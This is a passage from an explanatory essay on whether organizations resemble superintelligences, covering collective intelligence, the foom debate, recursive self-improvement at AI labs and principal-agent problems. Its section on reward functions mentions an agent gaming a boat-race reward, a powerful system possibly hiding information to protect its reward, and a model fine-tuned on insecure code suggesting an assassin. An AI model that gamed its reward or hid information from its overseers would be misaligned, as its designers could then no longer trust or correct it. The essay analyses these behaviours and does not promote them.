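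The best-known study in the survey is by Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues (2010). They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Woolley's team found the same pattern in groups. A single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to the intelligence of its smartest member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading other people's emotions, when they took turns speaking more evenly, and when more of them were women.

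Other psychologists doubted this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that the members' own intelligence explained around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from turn-taking or from having more women. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalyzed published data and found much weaker support for a general factor. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They concluded that the factor is real, and that how a group works together predicts it better than the members' skill does. Woolley was one of Riedl's co-authors, so the analysis was not independent of the original research, but it used far more data than the critics had.

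The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on Benthall's claim, because the studies compare groups with other groups. Even if collective intelligence is real, and a company could use it to predict which of its teams will do well, a team that scores higher than other teams may still score lower than one very able person. Nobody has tested a firm of 100,000 people this way.

### Kasparov against the World

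In a famous 1999 chess game, Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The game ran on a Microsoft website from June to October and lasted 62 moves. Anyone could join the World team. Its members had a day for each move, during which they could read the recommendations of four young experts and argue on an online forum. Then they voted, and the team played the most popular move.

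Both Yudkowsky and Miles cite the Kasparov versus the World chess game as evidence that strategic intelligence doesn't add up across people. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kasparov was apparently reading his opponents' forum and could see their plans. He also said he had never put so much effort into any other game. The typical voter would have lost to him very quickly, so the World played far better than its average member.

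The World team did this largely by following its strongest members. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of the four experts, suggested a new move on the World's tenth turn that made the game much harder for Kasparov. The other voters contributed by recognizing that she was worth listening to. The conditions of the jury theorem don't hold in a game like this. Most players will miss the best move in a difficult position, so each voter's chance of being right may be well below one half. People who follow the same recommendation also make the same mistakes. An extra voter mostly looks at moves that others have already considered.

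### Aircraft and Go

In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky describes companies as strongly superhuman at mental work that many people can do side by side. Boeing's best airliner, for example, is probably far superior to anything one of its engineers could design alone. On work that doesn't divide this way, he says, companies range from below human level to the level of a very good human. In 2010, before computers had mastered Go, a company the size of Microsoft could have played about as well as its strongest employee, but it would have lost to the world champion.

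Most of what a company does falls between these two examples. Yudkowsky thinks that large-scale business strategy is closer to Go, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their own chief executive. Miles agrees. He says that when a company outsmarts its competitors, it is usually because of a few unusually smart decision makers, not a hundred reasonably smart people working together. Neither offers data for this, and it would be hard to collect, since outsiders rarely learn what a company's smartest employee would have done instead.

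Miles also explains why organizations are so good at engineering. A rocket company can employ one person who is excellent at engines, another at aerodynamics and another at structures. Together they have a wider range of skills than any one person could have, although none of them is better at engines than the best engine designer. Miles calls this superhumanly broad intelligence, as opposed to superhumanly high intelligence. The distinction is useful, but it applies only to the skills. The rocket itself is better than any individual could design, because it needs all of those skills at once.

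Miles built a toy model for creative ideas, which don't divide into parts. Everyone suggests an idea, and the team keeps the best one. One person's ideas have an average quality of 100. The best idea averages about 107 in a team of two, about 125 in a team of a hundred, and about 135 in a team of a thousand. (Miles gave the standard deviation of one person's ideas as 20, but these results fit a figure near 10.) With a standard deviation of 10, asking seven billion people would raise the average only to about 164. Even the worst ideas the thousand-person team picks are ones an individual would hardly ever have, but the team never produces an idea that no human could think of.

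Miles considers even this too generous to companies, for two reasons. First, people's suggestions tend to resemble each other, so the thousandth adds less than it does in the model. Second, somebody has to recognize the best idea. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator took for a mistake. The move turned out to be central to winning the game. Miles argues that a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected it, even if an employee had suggested it, because it looked bad to every human who could judge.

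This second problem matters less when people can easily test an idea. An aircraft company can try thousands of wing shapes in a wind tunnel and keep the best one, even if nobody there understands why it works, but it can't try out thousands of mergers. So organizations will probably come closest to finding ideas beyond their members' understanding where tests are easy to run and give clear results. They will probably rely most on the judgment of a few senior people where a decision happens only once.

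### Whether weak thinkers add up to a strong one

Scott Alexander argued in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* that no number of weak thinkers adds up to a strong one. Similarly, AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists collaborating to invent general relativity would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded, because he was thinking on a qualitatively higher level.

Alexander's rule does not hold universally. By the jury theorem, 101 mediocre judges together make an excellent one, provided that the question is yes or no and their errors are independent. A human brain can think even though none of its tens of billions of cells can, so weak parts can evidently add up to a strong thinker if they have the right connections. But people connect to each other poorly. Yudkowsky points out in Arbital that a company that needs more thinking has to hire more humans, who communicate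 through speech and writing, while a machine might solve the same problem with one very big brain whose parts exchange information much faster. Alexander's rule is therefore most convincing for problems that somebody has to hold in mind all at once.

Physics has examples of tasks that need a large organization and tasks that don't. In 1964, six physicists published three short papers proposing the mechanism that predicts the Higgs boson. Several thousand more colleagues probably wouldn't have helped them. But none of the six, however brilliant, could have found the particle alone. That took until 2012 and required two teams of about three thousand people each, along with an accelerator 27 kilometers around.

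A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion tried to measure how scientific progress responds to more scientists. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of important discoveries hardly changed. He blamed organization, arguing that scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed however good it is.

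Others in the discussion had a different explanation, that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, required only making some graphene, attaching a few wires and taking measurements at low temperature. Within several years, a publishable experiment meant stacking two sheets of graphene with a layer of another material between them, placing wires in exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath. Blaming organization also seems to imply that science would advance as quickly as it does now if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s, which he doubted.

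The count doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because each predicts fewer advances per scientist. It also relies on lists of famous discoveries. If people remember about the same number of great discoveries from each generation, the total will look constant whatever scientists do. The count is therefore not a measure of what large groups can achieve.

AI research gives a clearer test. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong post, discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion that organizations as large as Google or the US Department of Defense might have no advantage over a small team in building human-level AI. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he said that as far as he could tell, nothing happens when a government tries to develop AI, though he allowed that this might change. Since then, companies with thousands of employees and enormous computing power have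 built the leading systems. A few people's ideas still mattered a great deal. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, but they did the work at Google, on its computers.

Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. A large group of ordinary people might never think like a quality superintelligence, but it might build one, so the lack of quality superintelligence may not limit organizations forever.

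### Efficiency as a test

Yudkowsky has a stricter test for whether something is a superintelligence. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two standards, each relative to some observer and some field:

- An agent is **epistemically efficient** if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong.
- It is **instrumentally efficient** if the observer can't think of a better strategy for achieving its goals than the one it chooses.

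The price of a heavily traded share roughly meets the first standard. It may turn out to be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in advance whether it is too high or too low. A strong chess program meets the second standard relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks foolish to that player, the player has probably missed something.

Companies meet neither standard. A company's share price commonly jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had considered a mistake for years. The mistake continued because those investors had no way to profit from correcting it. The market's estimate of a company's value can therefore be efficient even when the company is not. Yudkowsky adds that if companies were instrumentally efficient, anyone could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

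Companies could come closer to the first standard with internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. The odds combine what many people know, and the market rewards employees for being right rather than agreeable. Very few companies use these markets. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

A commenter on the Arbital page accepted that companies fail the test but doubted that this matters much. Efficiency means, roughly, being smarter in every way, while people who discuss AI safety usually have in mind systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter saw no reason why the danger should change in kind when the last human advantage disappears, and thought efficiency was sufficient for many of the things people worry about but necessary for almost none of them. Someone replied that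 the concept is a compact way to distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things like corporations, but admitted that people often assume more efficiency than their argument needs.

The commenter has the stronger argument about danger. An army can make mistakes that any historian could point out and still conquer its neighbor. But Yudkowsky's test does show that a company's years of blunders are no reason to expect a far more capable machine to blunder in the same way.

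### How versatile a superhuman intelligence has to be

Muehlhauser doubted that any company was superhuman because his standard was being at least as good as humans at nearly every skill, including composing music, manipulating people and proving theorems. Some organizations are better than the median human at particular things, such as digging oil wells, but he knew of none that was as good as humans at everything. He added that organizations share the limits of their members, such as brains that have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

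Benthall's test counts only the skills that an entity's goals call for, so an oil company's inability to write a symphony doesn't count against it. Benthall also pointed out that many organizations already have warehouses full of computers. Another reader argued that general intelligence is the ability to learn new skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could never learn anything except chess, but humans can learn the flute even though their distant ancestors never saw one. Benthall replied that an organization that needed someone to play the flute better than most people can would hire a flute player.

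Counting only relevant skills makes the test too easy, since even a pocket calculator has every skill its purpose requires. Muehlhauser's definition of optimization power avoids this problem by requiring breadth.

The point about hiring is stronger. A company entering a new business can hire a department of experts within a year, far faster than any individual could learn their professions. Muehlhauser asked only for something as good as humans or better, so a company that could hire the best person in every field would come close to meeting his standard, but only by matching those people. A company that employs the world's best flute player can play the flute no better than that player does. To be superhuman at nearly all tasks, it would have to do better than the best person at each of them, and hiring can't achieve this for tasks that people do alone.

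Hiring has practical limits too. An executive who knows no mathematics will struggle to tell which mathematician to hire, or when to take the mathematician's advice. A rich individual can also hire a flute player, but by Benthall's definition the two then form an organization.

Muehlhauser's list includes social manipulation, which is probably the skill on it that matters most to people who fear AI. Organizations are good at only part of it. In a face-to-face conversation, a company is no more persuasive than the person it sends. But it can show a thousand versions of an advertisement to a thousand groups of customers, keep the one that sells best, and repeat the test the next day, which no individual salesman could do.

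## Whether organizations can make themselves smarter

The fear of a foom goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is intellectual work. That machine could then design a better one still. People who write about AI call this **recursive self-improvement**, because the intelligence doing the improving is also what improves.

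Benthall's third premise was that organizations already make themselves smarter when they buy computers, hire analysts and pay for research. One of his readers denied this at first, then agreed that organizations improve themselves all the time but said the real issue was how far they could get. If an organization could easily become much more powerful, the reader argued, the ambitious ones would have done so by now. The reader therefore expected a sudden jump only if something new made it possible, such as being completely digital, which organizations are not. Another reader replied that computers had been taking over human tasks for decades and that progress was still gradual.

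The argument that ambitious organizations would already have made themselves smarter if they could works for methods they have had for a long time, such as reorganizing departments. It doesn't cover methods that are only a year or two old.

### Seven advantages of machines

In their 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon listed seven advantages that a machine mind could have over a human one. Three of these come from hardware:

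1. **Computing resources.** A machine can use far more hardware and energy than a human body can hold or supply.
2. **Speed.** Nerve signals travel at about 75 meters per second or less, and electronic signals travel millions of times faster.
3. **Serial depth.** This is the number of steps a mind can carry out one after another in a given time. Neurons fire so slowly that a brain can't quickly do any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row, so it does many things at once instead.

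Benthall accepted all this but replied that organizations, as he defined them, have the same hardware. He suspected that the best design for a mind might use both brains and computers. When another reader asked whether Google was really made mostly of humans, given its huge data centers, someone answered that the data centers, unlike the humans, don't have much agency.

His reply works for tasks that an organization has automated, but better hardware does little for tasks that have to wait for people. If a bank's software takes one second to assess a large loan and a committee takes a week to approve it, a computer twice as fast saves the bank half a second.

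The fourth advantage is copying. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program, and the copy starts out with everything the original has learned. A fast-food chain does something similar when it uses a manual to open a new restaurant, but this works because the chain has designed the jobs to need little skill. A hospital that wants a second excellent surgeon has to train one for many years or hire one from another hospital.

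The fifth is editing. Programmers can change one part of a program, test the new version beside the old one, and go back if it is worse. Organizations can edit their rules, pay schemes and software, and a parliament can abolish a ministry within a day. But they can change their employees only by training or replacing them. A company also can't run the same year twice, with the old structure and then the new, so it may never learn whether a reorganization helped.

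The sixth advantage is goal coordination. Copies of one AI could all want the same thing, so they would not need to bargain with or supervise each other. Organizations spend a great deal on getting people with different goals to work together. Copies that all want to cure malaria can cooperate easily, but copying an AI that wants to be in charge would create rivals.

The last is rationality. People make predictable mistakes, such as being overconfident, and a designer could try to build a machine that avoids them. Organizations have had some success in reducing these mistakes with checklists, audits and statistical forecasts. Internal prediction markets are still rare, which suggests that organizations could do much more.

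So organizations can have the hardware advantages in any task they have automated, and some of the last two. But they mostly can't copy or edit the people who do their hardest thinking, and copying and editing matter most for self-improvement.

### UberTool

Hanson described organizations that try to improve themselves explosively and asked why we don't believe in them, rather than asking which of a machine's advantages an organization could have.

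His first example opened the 2008 blog debate published as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Tools can aid each other in a loop, where A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, all of them may improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually run out soon, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate for a long time.

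He then imagined a company called UberTool, which asks an investor for millions to push a set of tools through such a storm. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, and will then more or less take over the world. The potential profit is so great that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that the chance was even that large.

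Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation comparable to the first animal or human brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. He saw very early what those tools would look like and led a skilled team that worked on them for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any small group could improve its way to dominance, this one had an excellent start. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive,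 even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had traveled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson then asked why we should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where UberTool would fail.

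Engelbart's story is only one case, and it is an imperfect test because his team lost its funding before it could show how far it would go. He also never said he would take over the world. But the case does show that having a correct vision and using tools to build better tools are not enough.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when success depends on a few crucial choices or when winning one round helps a competitor win the next, and smaller when competitors need each other's products or can see what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not win so completely. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily. A firm that finds a better way to think will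 have trouble keeping it secret, since its staff can leave and its customers can study the product.

### The super-city and the theory of betterness

*Is The City-ularity Near?*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, makes the same point about cities. Hanson estimated that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, not counting buildings. He put this at over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries, though his own figures give about 27%. The land is valuable mainly because people want to be near the other people there. The Earth has about 72,000 other areas of the same size, and anyone who could make people expect a similar city on one of them could make trillions.

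Nobody understands very well why New York works, and much of its layout dates from the time of horses and typewriters. Hanson imagined some brilliant people discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities. They use it to design a far better city, everybody moves there, and the designers spend the profits on better theories, better cities and finally a war machine with which they enslave the rest of us. Should we all race to find the theory first?

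Hanson thought not, because he didn't believe there was any such theory. A city works well when people get many details right, and each change has drawbacks as well as hoped-for benefits. He thought minds are similar. A mind has so many interdependent parts that nobody knows enough to redesign one from scratch, so minds improve gradually. Replying to a reader, he acknowledged that a few innovations have been unusually large, but said that most progress has come from many small gains.

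Hanson's 2011 post *The Betterness Explosion* describes someone who discovers a theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve himself, and so becomes better at improving the theory. After several rounds he can get better at business, politics or war, and he ends up ruling the world. The story sounds silly because "better" covers many different things. Better sleep and better jokes have little in common, and no single theory would help with both. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is similarly a summary of many separate mental abilities that have to be improved one by one.

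Hanson uses the three stories to challenge slightly different beliefs. The UberTool story challenges the belief that a small group can get far ahead by keeping its improvements to itself. The city story is about whether a complicated thing has a simple theory that somebody could use to redesign it, and the betterness story is about whether there is one thing to improve.

Programs are easier to experiment on than cities, which weakens the comparison between them. Moving a subway line takes years and annoys thousands of people, and there is no spare copy of the city to test changes on, whereas programmers can keep as many copies of a program as they have room for. Even if both improve only through small details, a program could get through those details much faster.

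As for betterness, some changes to a mind improve many abilities together, even though intelligence is broad. The changes that separate our brains from an early ape's did this, although our ancestors were not selected for mathematics or rocketry. More recently, when companies trained the same basic language model design on more text with more computers, it got better at translation, programming and medical questions at the same time. Hanson could fairly answer that thousands of engineers also spent years on the details.

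### A trial in Indian textile firms

*Does Management Matter?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2013) reported a randomized trial that measured what happened when large textile firms near Mumbai improved their management. Before the trial, many of the factories had no regular maintenance schedule, kept poor stock records, and rarely analyzed why cloth had flaws.

Consultants spent a month examining each factory in the trial. Bloom's team had randomly chosen some of the factories to receive four more months of free help adopting 38 standard practices, such as recording defects and holding daily meetings about them. These factories increased the share of the practices they used by about 38 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the control group. Their productivity rose 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners were opening more factories.

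This was a large gain from methods that manufacturers elsewhere had used for decades. The owners hadn't adopted them partly because they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would be profitable. So an organization can perform far worse than existing knowledge allows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms constantly make themselves as smart as they can.

Bloom and three of the same colleagues revisited the factories about nine years after the trial, in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated factories had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, most often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still clearly better managed than the control group. Many of the practices had spread to other factories owned by the same firms, but few to other firms.

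The mills' productivity did not keep growing at anything like 17% a year. At that rate it would have doubled in about four and a half years, and even sooner in a recursive process, where each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Better stock records helped the mills make cloth, but apparently didn't make the owners much better at inventing management practices. The trial was small, covering 17 firms that started from a low level, and it measured cloth output rather than the quality of thought. Still, it shows that organizations can lose some of what they have learned when the manager who learned it leaves. It also counts a little against Hanson's view that good ideas leak, because nearby competitors mostly failed to pick them up.

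### Why the gains come slowly

Yudkowsky thought that what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse makes it quicker to edit a document, but the person using it still thinks with the same brain. Likewise, a firm can buy better software or reorganize its departments, but it can't change the brains that come up with those changes. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs should gain more from past successes than human teams with tools.

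The difference is easiest to see in an example with computer chips, which Yudkowsky has also used to explain recursion. Suppose that engineers need 18 months of thought to double the speed of a chip. If they are human, every doubling takes them 18 months. Now suppose that the engineers are programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling still takes 18 months, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The total time for any number of doublings never exceeds

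18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Physical limits would stop this long before the chips became infinitely fast. The engineers might also run out of easy ideas. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the extra speed would cancel the extra difficulty, and every doubling would take 18 months again. So such a loop leads to an explosion only if the engineers improve faster than the problems get harder.

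The speedup also depends on how much of the work is inside the loop. If the programs do nine-tenths of the original work and humans do the rest at their usual pace, no doubling can take less than a tenth of 18 months, or about 54 days, however fast the chips become. That would still be very fast, but in an ordinary company the human share is much larger, so the gains are smaller.

### Companies that build their own researchers

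AI companies are a new case because they can rewrite part of their own intelligence. Under Benthall's definition, an AI company's models are part of the organization, just as its staff are, and the staff now use those models to build the next ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much this helps Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers saw staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

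The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into an index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers rather than working alone.

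Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that to 2 times.

Employees gave much higher figures for themselves in informal polls. Those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The two figures could both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast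 and the other 45% no faster, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast (0.45 + 0.55/12 is close to one-half). The slow part might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run.

There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the test scores are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The index relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that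 the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

Progress may instead have sped up because researchers found a better kind of model. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. But companies began releasing them in 2024, within the period that METR used as its baseline, so they explain the earlier acceleration better than the one since October 2025.

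Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work had been automated, but humans were still involved. A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed human editing. It also reports that staff handed 11.9% of changes over to AI entirely in September, up from 7.5% in April.

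DeepMind also has an index, built from 92 tests. Since April it had grown by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more investment and computing power. So DeepMind did not rule out a speed-up, and the 30% matches the lower of the two figures that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sounded less cautious at about the same time. He said that the company was starting on the path of recursive self-improvement and that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors.

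Neither company is an UberTool. Both have thousands of employees and enormous budgets, and neither has left its rivals far behind. But Hanson's stories are less reassuring about them than about Engelbart. The AI companies never needed a grand theory of minds to speed up their work, and their models also help with the small details that Hanson said held everybody back.

How much faster AI companies can go depends largely on the work that still needs people. DeepMind's staff choose the directions of research, design the experiments and work out why training fails. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement was probably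 3 to 12 months away, unless governments stepped in.

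## How organizations come to harm the people they serve

An organization isn't dangerous just because it outperforms people or improves itself. It can do great harm without the "mean" motives Benthall worried it might have. It can leave outsiders to bear the harm it causes, or pursue a number that poorly measures what people want. A few insiders can use it for their own ends, and its members can carry out orders that most of them would never have given.

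### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists have proved that if markets are perfectly competitive and people can trade everything they care about, self-interested trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) summarizes this result. It requires markets for the side effects of a deal on people who took no part in it, and most side effects have no market. A child who breathed the exhaust from leaded gasoline, for example, had never agreed on a price with the driver or the refinery. Even in perfect markets, people who start out with little have little influence on the outcome.

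Suppose a mill makes $3 million a year from a process that does $5 million of damage to fisheries downstream. The owners gain, but the region as a whole loses $2 million, even if nobody at the mill wants to harm the fishermen. A conscientious manager might pay for a cleaner process, but rival mills that don't can undercut him.

A single farmer can poison a stream, but organizations can do harm on a larger scale. Companies also have limited liability, so their shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company does more damage than it is worth, the victims bear the rest of the loss.

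### Paying for what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students the answers to a test.

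To see how much damage this can do, suppose a worker has ten hours and spends *m* of them on a task the employer can measure and *u* on one the employer can't. Both tasks are essential, so the result is worth √(*m* × *u*).

| Hours on *m* | Hours on *u* | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An even split is best. But if the employer pays only for *m*, every hour spent on *u* costs the worker money, so a worker who cares only about pay will spend all ten hours on *m*. An employer who watched only *m* would see it double, even though the worker produced nothing of value. If the worker spends nine hours on *m*, it is 80% higher than under an even split, while the real result is 40% lower.

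Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in a case like this the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure *m* well. They assumed that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, which in the example is ten hours. A worker on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse to split those hours evenly, but any bonus for *m*, however small, moves all the effort to *m*. They used this to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom penalize delay. Delay is infuriating and easy to measure, but a builder racing to avoid a penalty would stop paying attention to detail.

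They also described two other remedies. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, or let the worker own whatever the pay scheme misses. Fast-food chains use the second remedy with franchisees, who keep at least 90% of their sales and lose money themselves if they let the restaurant decline. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit.

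The zero in the last row of the table is an extreme case, because it assumes that both tasks are essential and that the worker doesn't care about the result. Many teachers would keep encouraging curiosity even if it lowered their pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that a bonus for one task does less harm, and may help, when doing that task makes the other one easier.

A company is in much the same position as the worker. Its customers and shareholders reward it for this year's sales and profits, but hardly anyone pays it for how its product will affect customers' health in thirty years. Most of its employees earn fixed wages, which reduces the problem. But its top executives often receive much of their pay in shares, so the people whose duties are hardest to measure have the strongest incentives.

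### Contracts with gaps and AI systems with the wrong goals

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who design AI systems face a problem that lawyers and economists have studied for decades. Ideally, a principal would get an agent to do what the principal wants through a complete contract, which specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

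Designers often train an AI system with a **reward function**, a rule that scores what the system does. It works like a contract, and it has gaps for similar reasons:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions go wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties can't foresee everything | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking of and drafting more terms is expensive | So is more engineering |
| A court couldn't check whether someone had kept the term | Nobody knows how to train a system on that goal |
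| The parties expect to renegotiate | Designers expect to revise the reward |
| The parties leave some questions to a judge | Designers leave some questions to a third party |
| One party hides what it knows | A powerful system might hide information to protect its present reward |

OpenAI once trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to score highly by circling a few targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes in choosing rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

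They use another example to show why people cope better with gaps in their instructions. A robot earns a reward for every box it moves across a room. The reward doesn't account for vases, so when one is in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also covers only boxes will walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom have added unwritten terms to her contract.

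A human mover also has wishes of her own, so her employer has to pay her to put them aside. An AI system's designers choose its goal, but they and the system are still in conflict once the reward differs from what they meant. Hadfield and Koh (2025) add in *An Economy of AI Agents* that nobody can read a modern system's goals the way a judge reads a contract. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code, and it also began suggesting that people who complained about their spouses hire an assassin.

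This comparison favors organizations. A company's official goals may be as full of gaps as the robot's, but the company acts through people who know not to break a vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of Google, whose software labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Google had reasons to avoid this that were not built into the software, including its employees' ethics and the reactions of its users and advertisers. These reasons protect outsiders only if the staff are willing to act on them and the public finds out what the company is doing.

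### Insiders and orders

Sometimes the people inside an organization harm those it serves by using their authority for their own gain. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's way in practice. Shareholders can vote out directors and voters can remove a government, but managers and officials know far more about what is happening, so they hold much of the real authority. They can use it to earn more than it would take to make the work worthwhile for them, an excess economists call an agency rent, or to steal.

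Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is a well-known example. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, made at least $30 million from partnerships he ran that traded with the company. Enron's board had waived its own conflict-of-interest rules to allow this. Fastow used the company to make money for himself, which is a human purpose rather than an alien one.

Closer supervision also has a drawback. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to learn about the job. A principal can therefore do better by staying ignorant, because the agent can then trust it not to interfere.

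Obedience differs in that the people who do the harm may hate it. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded a German police battalion of about 500 men, ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a town in occupied Poland. He was visibly upset, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting started, but most continued, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

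Most of the men at Józefów obeyed, even though they could have refused without much risk. This is strong evidence against one Benthall reader's hope that members could be relied on to hold an organization back from goals they would hate.

### What the cigarette makers knew

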